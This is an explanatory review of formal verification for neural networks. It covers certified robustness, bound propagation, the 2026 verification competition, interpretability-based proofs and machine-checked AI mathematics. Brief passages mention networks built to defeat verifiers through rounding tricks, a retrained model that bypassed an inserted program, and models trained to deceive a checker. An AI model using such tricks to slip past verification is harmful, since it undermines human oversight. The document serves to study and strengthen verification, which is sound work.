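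Developers can keep L at 1 in several ways. They can add a penalty to the objective that pulls each layer's weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths. In practice this gets close to orthogonality without reaching it, and small excesses multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers amplifies changes by a factor of 1.05, the bound for the network is above 11. Developers can instead train a free matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, which is orthogonal for every θ. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the result is a rotation, and training changes only the angle. Developers can also change the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

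Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate proves that it stays wrong for every similar image. The method also doesn't carry over easily to language models, because their attention layers, which combine information from different words, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no modified attention layer that gives certificates comparable to those for image networks.

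Software can also break the guarantee. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one widely cited certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of test images, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance. A more general problem is that a standard method for estimating L approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, the estimate will be too small and the certified radius too large.

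### A certificate that holds throughout training

Some layers compute their output by solving an equation. The layers in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, from November 2026, describe consumers that share a limited resource. In the main application, the resource is a pool of short RNA molecules and the consumers are the sites they bind to on other RNA. If M is the total resource, f the amount left free and xⱼ the abundance of consumer j, then

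M = f + Σ xⱼ f/(Kⱼ + f)

The fraction f/(Kⱼ + f) is the consumer's occupancy, the share of its sites that hold some of the resource. A larger Kⱼ means weaker binding.

If M is 3 and there is one consumer with abundance 4 and K = 1, then f = 1 and half of the consumer's sites are occupied. Adding a competitor with abundance 3.5 and the same K lowers the free amount to 0.5 and the first consumer's occupancy to a third. Adding a competitor always lowers both. It makes the right-hand side too large at the old value of f, and since that side increases with f, the free amount has to fall, and occupancy falls with it. The argument needs only positive K values and occupancy curves that rise with f.

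In the trainable version, a small network computes each K from seven features of the binding site, and its last step can only output positive numbers. More generally, Proposition 5 states that if K is positive and the occupancy curve has the required shape for every setting of the trained parameters, the certificate holds at every step of training, for any optimiser, loss or dataset.

Besides K > 0, the proposition assumes that abundances aren't negative, the total is positive, the layer conserves the resource, and each occupancy curve is smooth and rises strictly from 0 towards 1. It also relies on an earlier theorem about several interacting pools of resource. That theorem assumes that more free resource in one pool never increases what consumers take up in another. Under this assumption, the direction of every effect is certain exactly when a matrix of derivatives is a nonsingular M-matrix,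 which here means that its inverse has no negative entries.

With a single pool, the matrix is diagonal and every diagonal entry is at least 1, so the condition always holds. It can fail when pools are coupled, even if every K is positive. The claim about any training run is therefore unconditional only for the single-pool layer. For coupled pools, it also requires a proof that no setting of the weights violates the condition.

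The researchers trained a single-pool layer and recorded the certificate at each of the 300 steps. On RNA molecules held out from training, the layer's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.112 with the measurements, against 0.095 for an ordinary network of the same size, and both correlations are weak. The certificate establishes the direction of an effect but not its size. An untrained version of the model predicted the right direction in two laboratory studies but overestimated one of the thresholds fifteenfold.

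### Putting the property into the objective

For many properties, nobody knows a suitable architecture. Developers can instead add a penalty for violations to the training objective. The rules for constructing this penalty, called differentiable logics, turn a logical statement into a number that gradient descent can improve. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares these logics.

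In a logic called DL2, the statement a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), which is zero if the statement is true and otherwise equals the size of the violation. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, a network might be required to predict a stopping distance at 50 km/h that is no longer than the one at 60 km/h, and a distance at 60 km/h of at most 100 metres. If it predicts 30 metres at 50 km/h and 27 metres at 60 km/h, the penalty is 3 + 0 = 3.

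These translations distort the logic in some way. In DL2, writing the same condition twice doubles the penalty, although the repetition doesn't change the logical meaning. Gödel logic avoids this by giving "and" the truth value of its worst part. But then improving any other part leaves the truth value unchanged, so gradient descent adjusts the weights only to improve the worst part. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can simultaneously improve whenever any part improves, stay the same when a part is repeated, and give the same result however the parts are grouped. Affeldt and colleagues formalised these logics in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, and in doing so found and fixed errors in earlier work.

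Even if the property were translated perfectly into a penalty, a low penalty would not prove that the network satisfies it. Training computes the penalty at finitely many inputs, and the property may fail between them. A low average can also include large violations. If the mean penalty over 10,000 pairs of speeds is 0.001 metres, one pair could still be wrong by 10 metres. And because the penalty is only one term of the objective, minimising the total may leave some violation where this allows a better fit to the data. Affeldt and colleagues therefore treat training towards a property and verifying it as separate tasks.

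### Minimising an upper bound on the worst case

Certified training puts a proof inside the objective. Suppose a classifier must be locally robust around a training photograph. The relevant loss is the worst one among all the permitted images, which is too expensive to compute exactly. Adversarial training searches for a bad image and minimises the loss there. Since the search may miss the worst image, this loss is a lower bound. Certified training instead uses a fast verifier to compute a loss that no permitted image can exceed. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the relation:

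loss at the worst image found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

With the logarithmic loss, a certified loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the network gives the correct label a probability above one half on every permitted image, which proves robustness around this photograph. If the search had found a worst loss of 0.5, that would not have proved robustness, because the search might have missed an image with a loss of 2.

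The proof covers only the photographs for which the bound is low enough, and a new photograph needs its own check. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness.

The upper bound is often far above the true worst case, and minimising it makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. Newer methods compromise by minimising a quantity that is no longer an upper bound on the worst case. SABR computes the bound for a smaller region around the worst image that the search found, and MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the certified loss and the adversarial loss. Training with these methods only makes the network easier to verify, and the guarantee has to come from verification afterwards.

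### Covering every input

Two other approaches seek a guarantee for all inputs to one finished network, rather than for all weights. Aircraft collision avoidance suits them because the correct outputs already exist. For the future system ACAS X, engineers computed a table that lists the best instruction to the pilot for each combination of values such as distance and heading. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, far more than current avionics have. Neural networks can compress the table, but they make mistakes.

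Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run the trained networks on every entry of the table and store each entry that a network gets wrong. In flight, the system looks in this list of corrections first and asks the network only if it finds nothing. They built such "Safety Nets" for two simplified open-source versions of ACAS X:

| | Horizontal manoeuvres | Vertical manoeuvres |
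|---|---|---|
| Table entries checked | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table on every entry, so it needs no statistical bound for unseen inputs. Worse training only makes the list of corrections longer. In this sense the guarantee again holds whatever the weights are, as long as someone repeats the sweep after each change to the network.

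The guarantee applies only to the grid points. The horizontal system has 32 values for distances up to 56,000 feet and 41 values for each of two angles, and it rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point. For an earlier Safety Net, Damour and colleagues used formal verifiers to prove agreement over 304,000 continuous regions, though only for one pair of aircraft speeds. Christensen and colleagues also fix both speeds in their horizontal version, at 200 feet per second. They estimate that the full horizontal system would have around 1.2 billion states per network, compared with 53,792 in their version.

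Some networks need no training. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an architecture and a specification in plain language, such as the rule for the check digit on a payment card. The model wrote a short Python program that sets every weight. The researchers then tried to prove that the network is correct on every input in a stated domain.

They succeeded for 12 of 15 networks, the largest with 194,618 weights. One of the 12 calculates the day of the week, and its answer was one day off for every date until they corrected a constant that the model had reproduced incorrectly. The network that checks card numbers has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but the digits affect its answer only through sums inside the network. A program that tracked these sums found 145 reachable states in about 0.1 seconds.

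These proofs also cover rounding. The usual 32-bit number format represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a layer uses whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to no more than that, the computer never rounds, whatever order it adds them in. A similar argument works for short binary fractions.

In another test, fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote a network for one of 30 new specifications. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 25 of the networks as exact. The other five, which calculate income tax, were within 11 cents of the correct amount at every whole dollar up to $2 million. An open model with 27 billion parameters passed 23 of the 30, or 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

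The proofs show where a network stops working, which tests can miss. A shortest-path network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but it is exact only for distances up to 4,096 and outputs 4,096 for anything longer. When the researchers altered single weights in their networks, 20,000 random tests missed 42 of the 567 alterations that made a network wrong.

Networks with the same architectures, trained by gradient descent, learned to check Sudoku grids perfectly, but their accuracy on card numbers was still 49% to 51%, no better than guessing, after 10.2 million examples. Every network here implements a rule that someone could write down, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an ordinary program is simpler if the rule is all one needs. They did not certify any transformers, the kind of network used in current language models.

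### The cost in accuracy and the need for a formula

Safety Nets need extra memory to provide their guarantee, whereas most other methods lose accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four certified training methods on small colour photographs in ten classes. For the larger of two permitted changes, 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, they looked for networks with at least 40% ordinary accuracy and 25% certified accuracy, which shows how modest expectations are. For changes of that size, progress has stalled, and methods from 2019 and 2020 are still among the best. They also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images, which makes published results look better than they should.

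Lipschitz networks have improved with scale. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes versions with billions of weights that beat earlier ones by 8% at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. More data also helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy.

Even with better accuracy, each of these methods would still need a formula as its specification, and its proof would be only as good as that formula. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network for an outdated tax schedule would pass certification just as easily as one for the current schedule.

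The available formulas are too weak to guarantee honesty. Engineers could build a forecaster that computes a positive score for a statement and another for its negation, and reports each score's share of the total. The two probabilities would then add up to 1 for every setting of the weights. But reports of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain add up to 1 whether the posterior probability of rain is 0.9 or 0.7. To rule out a report of 0.9 when the posterior is 0.7, a formula would have to contain the posterior as well as the network's inputs and outputs.

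## The view that the finished network should be verified

Most of the methods described so far restrict a network's architecture or its training. Researchers in neural network verification can leave both unchanged and try to prove a property of the finished network, with whatever weights training produced.

### Looking for a counterexample

A verifier has to find either a counterexample, which is an allowed input whose output breaks the specification, or a proof that none exists. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

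A single counterexample is enough to disprove a property, and verifiers usually begin with a quick search for one by gradient descent. If the search fails, a counterexample may still exist, so a proof needs a method that covers every allowed input at once. The usual method is bound propagation, which computes a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* has a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

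y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

Suppose the property to prove is that z never exceeds 3. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works out the range of each number from the ranges in the layer before. Both y₁ and y₂ lie in [−2, 2], so z must lie in [−4, 4]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

The range is too wide because the method doesn't account for y₁ and y₂ sharing their inputs. For y₁ to equal 2, x₂ must be 1, and for y₂ to equal 2, x₂ must be −1, so they can't both be 2. A method called CROWN avoids this mistake by working backwards from the output, replacing each number with its formula in terms of the layer before. This gives z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. This range is exact and proves the property.

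Interval bounds get worse with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. In one experiment in the same paper, a verifier used interval bounds for some of the intermediate layers of networks with 256 neurons per layer. Compared with using CROWN throughout, this barely changed the final lower bound with two layers, but shifted it by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six.

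### Straight lines around a bend

So far the example contains only additions and subtractions, so substitution is exact. Real networks also apply activations such as ReLU. Change the output to

o = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)

and suppose the property to prove is that o never exceeds 2.5. The true maximum is 2.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a ReLU neuron stable if its input range doesn't cross zero. If the input is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if it is never positive, ReLU always outputs zero. In both cases, the verifier can substitute an exact straight-line formula. But y₁ and y₂ range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, and no single straight-line formula describes either one exactly.

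The verifier therefore encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the example it is (y + 2)/2, so

o ≤ (y₁ + 2)/2 + (y₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Interval bounds would have given 4. The new bound is tighter but still above 2.5, so the verifier cannot yet determine whether the property holds.

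The choice of α affects the lower bound. With α = 1 for both neurons, o ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. With α = 0, o ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. In a larger network the best slope differs from neuron to neuron. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes in detail a refinement called α-CROWN, which finds good slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so stopping early makes the bound looser but never false, and nobody has to prove that the gradient descent reaches a minimum.

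### Splitting the problem into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a complete verifier uses branch and bound. Instead of splitting the input region, it can split on an unstable neuron and treat the two sides of the bend separately:

- If y₁ is negative, ReLU(y₁) is 0, so o = ReLU(y₂), which is at most 2.
- If y₁ is zero or more, ReLU(y₁) = y₁, and the best bound on o is still 3, so the verifier splits again on y₂.
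  - If y₂ is also zero or more, o = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If y₂ is negative, o = y₁, which is at most 2.

All three final cases give a bound of 2, so the property is proved.

The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, so 50 unstable neurons allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good bounds settle most branches early, and the leading tools process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. But verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network.

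The difficulty also depends on how wide the set of allowed inputs is. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. Then y₁ and y₂ are both at least 0.3, so both neurons are stable and o is exactly 2x₁. The verifier can now handle the same network without approximation or splitting. As the input set widens, more neurons become unstable. Each adds some error to the bounds, and Das and colleagues point out that these errors compound from layer to layer.

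### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition tests what these methods can verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one, which discourages guessing.

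The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods above. It solved 3,409 instances, or 94%. Of these, 2,073 were proofs and 1,336 were counterexamples, so in about two-fifths of the solved instances the tool showed that the network lacked the property. The results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Weights per network | Allowed inputs | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 proved |
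| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes to every pixel, at five sizes | 0 of 45 proved, 36 refuted |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges for 5 flight measurements | 139 of 186 proved, 47 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Ranges for 30 numbers that represent a sentence | 418 of 1,080 proved, 662 refuted |
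| Drone controller | 275 | Regions of 6 measurements | 68 of 80 proved, 12 refuted |

The photograph classifier is the largest network listed, but it doesn't show that verification is close to working for large language models, which have billions of weights. Each proof for the classifier covers only one photograph, and some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change.

The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but they are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. They also replace layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The winner could not decide 77 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each. It would probably do better on typical images, because the benchmark leaves out images that a simple form of CROWN can verify.

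One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it. The benchmark's designers also removed images for which a search found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining images may not expose an unsound verifier. If nearly all the properties are true, a tool that wrongly reports proofs will rarely be caught. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

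Good verification tools can fail on small networks. The drone controller has only 275 weights, but PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the controller's 68 true properties. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten by a program called ReluSplitter. Each rewritten network computes the same outputs as the original but has more unstable neurons, which makes it harder to verify.

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, mainly because most of them are false. The winning tool disproved 36, and the other nine remain undecided.

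Networks trained to be verifiable can also be hard to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers produced by certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For one classifier, it timed out on 14% of the test images. Another benchmark in the competition draws on these networks and deliberately includes some of the images on which the verifier had timed out. The winner solved 38 of its 60 instances.

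### Whether to trust the verifier

Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in the regular part of the competition, which contains 24 of the 30 benchmarks. These results include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but failed to supply a valid one. An early version of Agate produced 955 of the incorrect results, and its developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Most of the 1,135 errors occurred on the sentence classifiers, which are among the smallest networks. The winning tool made one error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

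The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect results and solved 92% of all instances. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Such tools make verifiers much easier to build, but they may also lead people to rely on proofs from programs that no human wrote line by line.

A counterexample is easy to check, but a "proved" result is only as reliable as the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program could check it. Until then, agreement between tools is useful evidence, although several of them share a library and so are not fully independent.

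### Memory

Bound propagation also needs a lot of memory, because the standard programs keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single GPU. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways to divide this load between two GPUs. Dividing both the weights and the computation cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But this method had to use interval bounds for some intermediate layers, which made the bounds much looser in deep networks. The other method stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and reassembles a matrix only when the program needs it. It gave exactly the same bounds as one GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers.

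Neither method removes the main limit during branch and bound, which is that most of the memory goes to the slopes α. The verifier has to store these separately for individual neurons, so spreading the weights over more GPUs won't be enough to verify much larger networks.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

The proofs so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity give two examples in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because the computer has no room for the extra 1. If it subtracts first, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The number format also matters, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

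A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order on each run, so the same input can give slightly different outputs. A more precise verifier doesn't solve this problem, because it would still describe a network that computes with real numbers, not the one that runs. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the real-number output and still fail to bound the output the computer produces. They also built networks whose behavior depends on details of the computer such as the order of addition, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

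Rounding errors are usually tiny in a network that nobody has tampered with, so a property that holds by a wide margin will probably still hold despite them. The danger is greater when the margin is narrow or the network comes from somebody with a reason to deceive the verifier. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that their own tool's guarantees, like those of the leading tools, hold only if rounding errors are ignored.

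One alternative is to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that general software verifiers don't scale well to large networks, so people use real-number models or testing instead. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where engineers can limit the rounding error in advance. The whole-number networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified avoid rounding altogether, but most trained networks don't have whole-number weights.

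Rounding also led the competition to change its rules. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's input limits by a small tolerance. If a specification allowed a pixel to be at most 0.5, for example, an image with a pixel of 0.50001 could count. If every image within the limit was safe, one tool could correctly prove the property while another received credit for refuting it.

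Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must obey the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof was wrong. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the organisers penalise neither the tool that submitted the counterexample nor the tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because their reference run also rounds its results. Whether a counterexample very close to the boundary counts still depends on the software that runs the network.

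### Proofs from understanding the mechanism

Bound propagation works through a network's arithmetic without using any explanation of what the arithmetic is for. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the algorithm that the weights implement. If they succeed, their explanation might make a proof much shorter.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 very small transformers. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to output the largest. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, rather than robustness around a single input.

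The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. It would also become impossible with longer lists or larger numbers.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks use a simple method. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and the network then copies that number to the output. Understanding this method let them prove that a network is right on a list if it is right on every list that keeps the same largest and last numbers and contains at most one other value from the original. They then had to check only lists with at most three different numbers. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every list, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

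A proof that used more of the explanation needed only about 2²¹ operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70.2%, though the networks' actual accuracy was unchanged. The guarantee fell because the networks' weights follow the simple pattern only approximately, and a proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible.

These leftover errors are the main obstacle to larger proofs. Each may be small, and in practice they may largely cancel out, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up. With a cruder treatment of the errors, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, a large network could be reliable even though nobody can give a short proof that it is.

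*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) instead recommends the method as a test of explanations. A more accurate explanation should lead to a tighter bound, so the tightness of the bound shows how much of the network's behaviour the explanation has captured.

Later work has tried to extend the approach. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method by Hadad and colleagues that uses verifiers to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular task. Each circuit provably agrees with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs. The same paper notes that this method and the one by Gross and colleagues work only on small models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove statements about attention, such as which words receive the most weight, that hold for every input in a small region around an example.

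*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies a circuit in a model about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The circuit determines whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani proved that the circuit matches a short program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that each of its three connections is necessary for some of those prompts. The proofs use exact arithmetic and took 67 seconds.

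But this model differed from an ordinary trained one because Somani had changed its activation and attention functions, removed its normalisation layers, replaced some attention heads with short programs and then adjusted the programs' outputs. Small circuits taken directly from the trained model were nearly, but never exactly, right on new prompts. For closing brackets, a task of the same kind, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify".

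Inserting a program into a network doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. In an early experiment on a model with about 8,000 weights, retraining after the replacement restored the correct behaviour, but the model had learned to bypass the program. For the larger model, Somani therefore froze all the other weights so that the final adjustment could not create a new bypass.

Mechanistic understanding matters for honesty in particular, because if researchers could locate a system's own model of the world inside the network, they might be able to write honesty as a specification. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how far current tools are from this. To read a language model's internal states, researchers often train a simpler replacement network whose features people can label, such as "growing a pathogen" or "workplace culture". Ladner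 and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of one replacement network for GPT-2, the overlap was only 0.27, where 1 would mean identical features.

They then adapted a verifier to bound the difference between the replacement network and the part of the language model it replaces, over a whole region of similar sentences. The difference grew in later layers, and they think it may be too large there for meaningful interpretation. Training one replacement network with a verifier's bounds in its objective lowered the proved limit on the difference by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 leading features that the feature would stay among the most active. The language model may be partly responsible, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

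These proofs cover one layer at a time. Verifiers can't yet carry a set of sentences through the whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built the input region for each layer separately. A proof about honesty would have to connect the question a user types, the place where the network represents its belief, and the answer it gives.

### No formula for a true sentence

The two sentence classifiers in the competition show what verifiers can currently prove about language. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. To create a specification, the designers generate variations of a sentence that have the same meaning. A language model converts each variation into 30 numbers, and the designers draw the smallest box that contains all the results. The classifier must label every point in the box as relevant.

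The proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Even if the proof covered every possible paraphrase, it would show only that the classifier recognises the question, and the chatbot could still answer that it is human.

To prove that the chatbot tells the truth, a verifier would need a formula for "this sentence is true", and nobody has one. The method of Gross and colleagues can handle any measure of performance that has a formal specification. Their task has one because anyone can compute the largest of four numbers. But whether a bridge is closed is not part of the network's input or output. If the system answers "yes" to the same question on Monday, when the bridge is closed, and on Tuesday, when it is open, a formula that uses only the input and output gives the same result both days, even though the answer is true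 on only one of them.

Adding the state of the bridge to the specification would solve this case, but somebody would first have to find out whether the bridge was closed. For most questions in history, medicine or politics, no complete list of correct answers exists. Developers could use a second AI model to rate whether each answer is true, and a verifier might prove that the first network always gives answers the second model rates as true. If the second model rated a popular myth as true, the proof would also hold for a network that repeats the myth.

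## The view that proofs should cover the outputs and the surrounding system

Verifiers struggle with large networks, but a network's answer may be short and easy to check. If a network answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying, without looking at the network's weights. Some researchers would therefore require a proof about the network's output instead of about the network itself.

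In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a version of this approach that does not depend on how the AI system was built. It applies even if the developers chose a poor objective or training stopped far from the minimum. A badly trained network would fail the check more often and so be less useful, but the check would still reject its wrong answers.

### Proofs that a program can check

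This approach has worked best in mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem.

An invariant subspace is a line, a plane or a larger flat set through the origin that a linear transformation maps into itself. For example, a transformation that doubles the width of a drawing and triples its height keeps every point of the horizontal axis on that axis. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, every complex linear transformation in a finite number of dimensions keeps some line in place like this, which lets mathematicians break it into simpler pieces. The open question was about a space with infinitely many dimensions, where each vector is an endless list of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Claude constructed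 a transformation of this space that has no closed invariant subspace except the two trivial ones, the zero vector and the whole space. ("Closed" means that the subspace contains all its limit points.)

Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a program can check. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from its source files for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and ran three separate checkers on it, written in C++, Rust and Lean. All three accepted the proof. It rests on three axioms, all standard in Lean. When the auditors removed one of them from the list of permitted axioms, the Rust checker rejected the proof, as it should.

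In 2023, Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming the opposite result. Enflo had constructed an early counterexample for a broader class of spaces, so his opinion carried weight. But a proof checker applies the same rules to every step, regardless of who wrote it or what objective the model was trained on. It would reject an invalid step from a model trained to deceive people.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code by humans, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People therefore don't have to read the proof, which may be far too long. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. Novaknown's *Machines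 Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accept it.

Someone still has to read the theorem's statement, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes what the file states. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a formal version of the question, requires the space to have at least two dimensions. Without this condition, any transformation of a line would count as a counterexample, because a one-dimensional space has only the two trivial subspaces. To check for errors of this kind, the auditors of Claude's proof expanded every definition in the statement. They also confirmed that the statement concerns the right type of space, because counterexamples for the broader type had existed since the 1980s.

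Novaknown reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs combines careful review of each new problem statement with automatic checks of the solutions.

Most questions that people ask a language model, such as whether a bridge is closed, can't be stated exactly and have no checker for their answers. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a detailed model of the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, as would a specification for honesty. Software is closer to mathematics in this respect. If an AI system translates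 a program into another language, for example, the specification can require both versions to behave identically.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for systems that act in the physical world. They combine three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
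- The verifier establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

The network specifications described earlier relate inputs to outputs. A world model allows specifications about outcomes, such as whether the lights stay on.

Consider a much simplified electricity grid, run by an AI controller that nobody has verified. The grid should stay close to 50 hertz, and its frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply. In the world model, each megawatt of imbalance changes the frequency by 0.01 hertz per second. If the controller schedules u megawatts more than the forecast demand, and actual demand exceeds the forecast by d megawatts, a frequency of f becomes

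f + 0.01(u − d), with d anywhere from −10 to 10

The model assigns no probabilities to the values of d, so the verifier has to allow for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment, called nondeterminism, for human behaviour because it doesn't require anyone to predict what people will do.

The specification is that the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

Suppose the frequency is 49.7 and the AI system proposes 5 extra megawatts. In the worst case, demand is 10 megawatts above the forecast and the frequency falls by 0.05 each second. If demand is 10 megawatts below the forecast, the frequency rises by 0.15 each second. After four seconds, the frequency must be between 49.50 and 50.30, so the verifier approves the schedule for four seconds. It approves nothing longer because the frequency could be 49.45 after five seconds.

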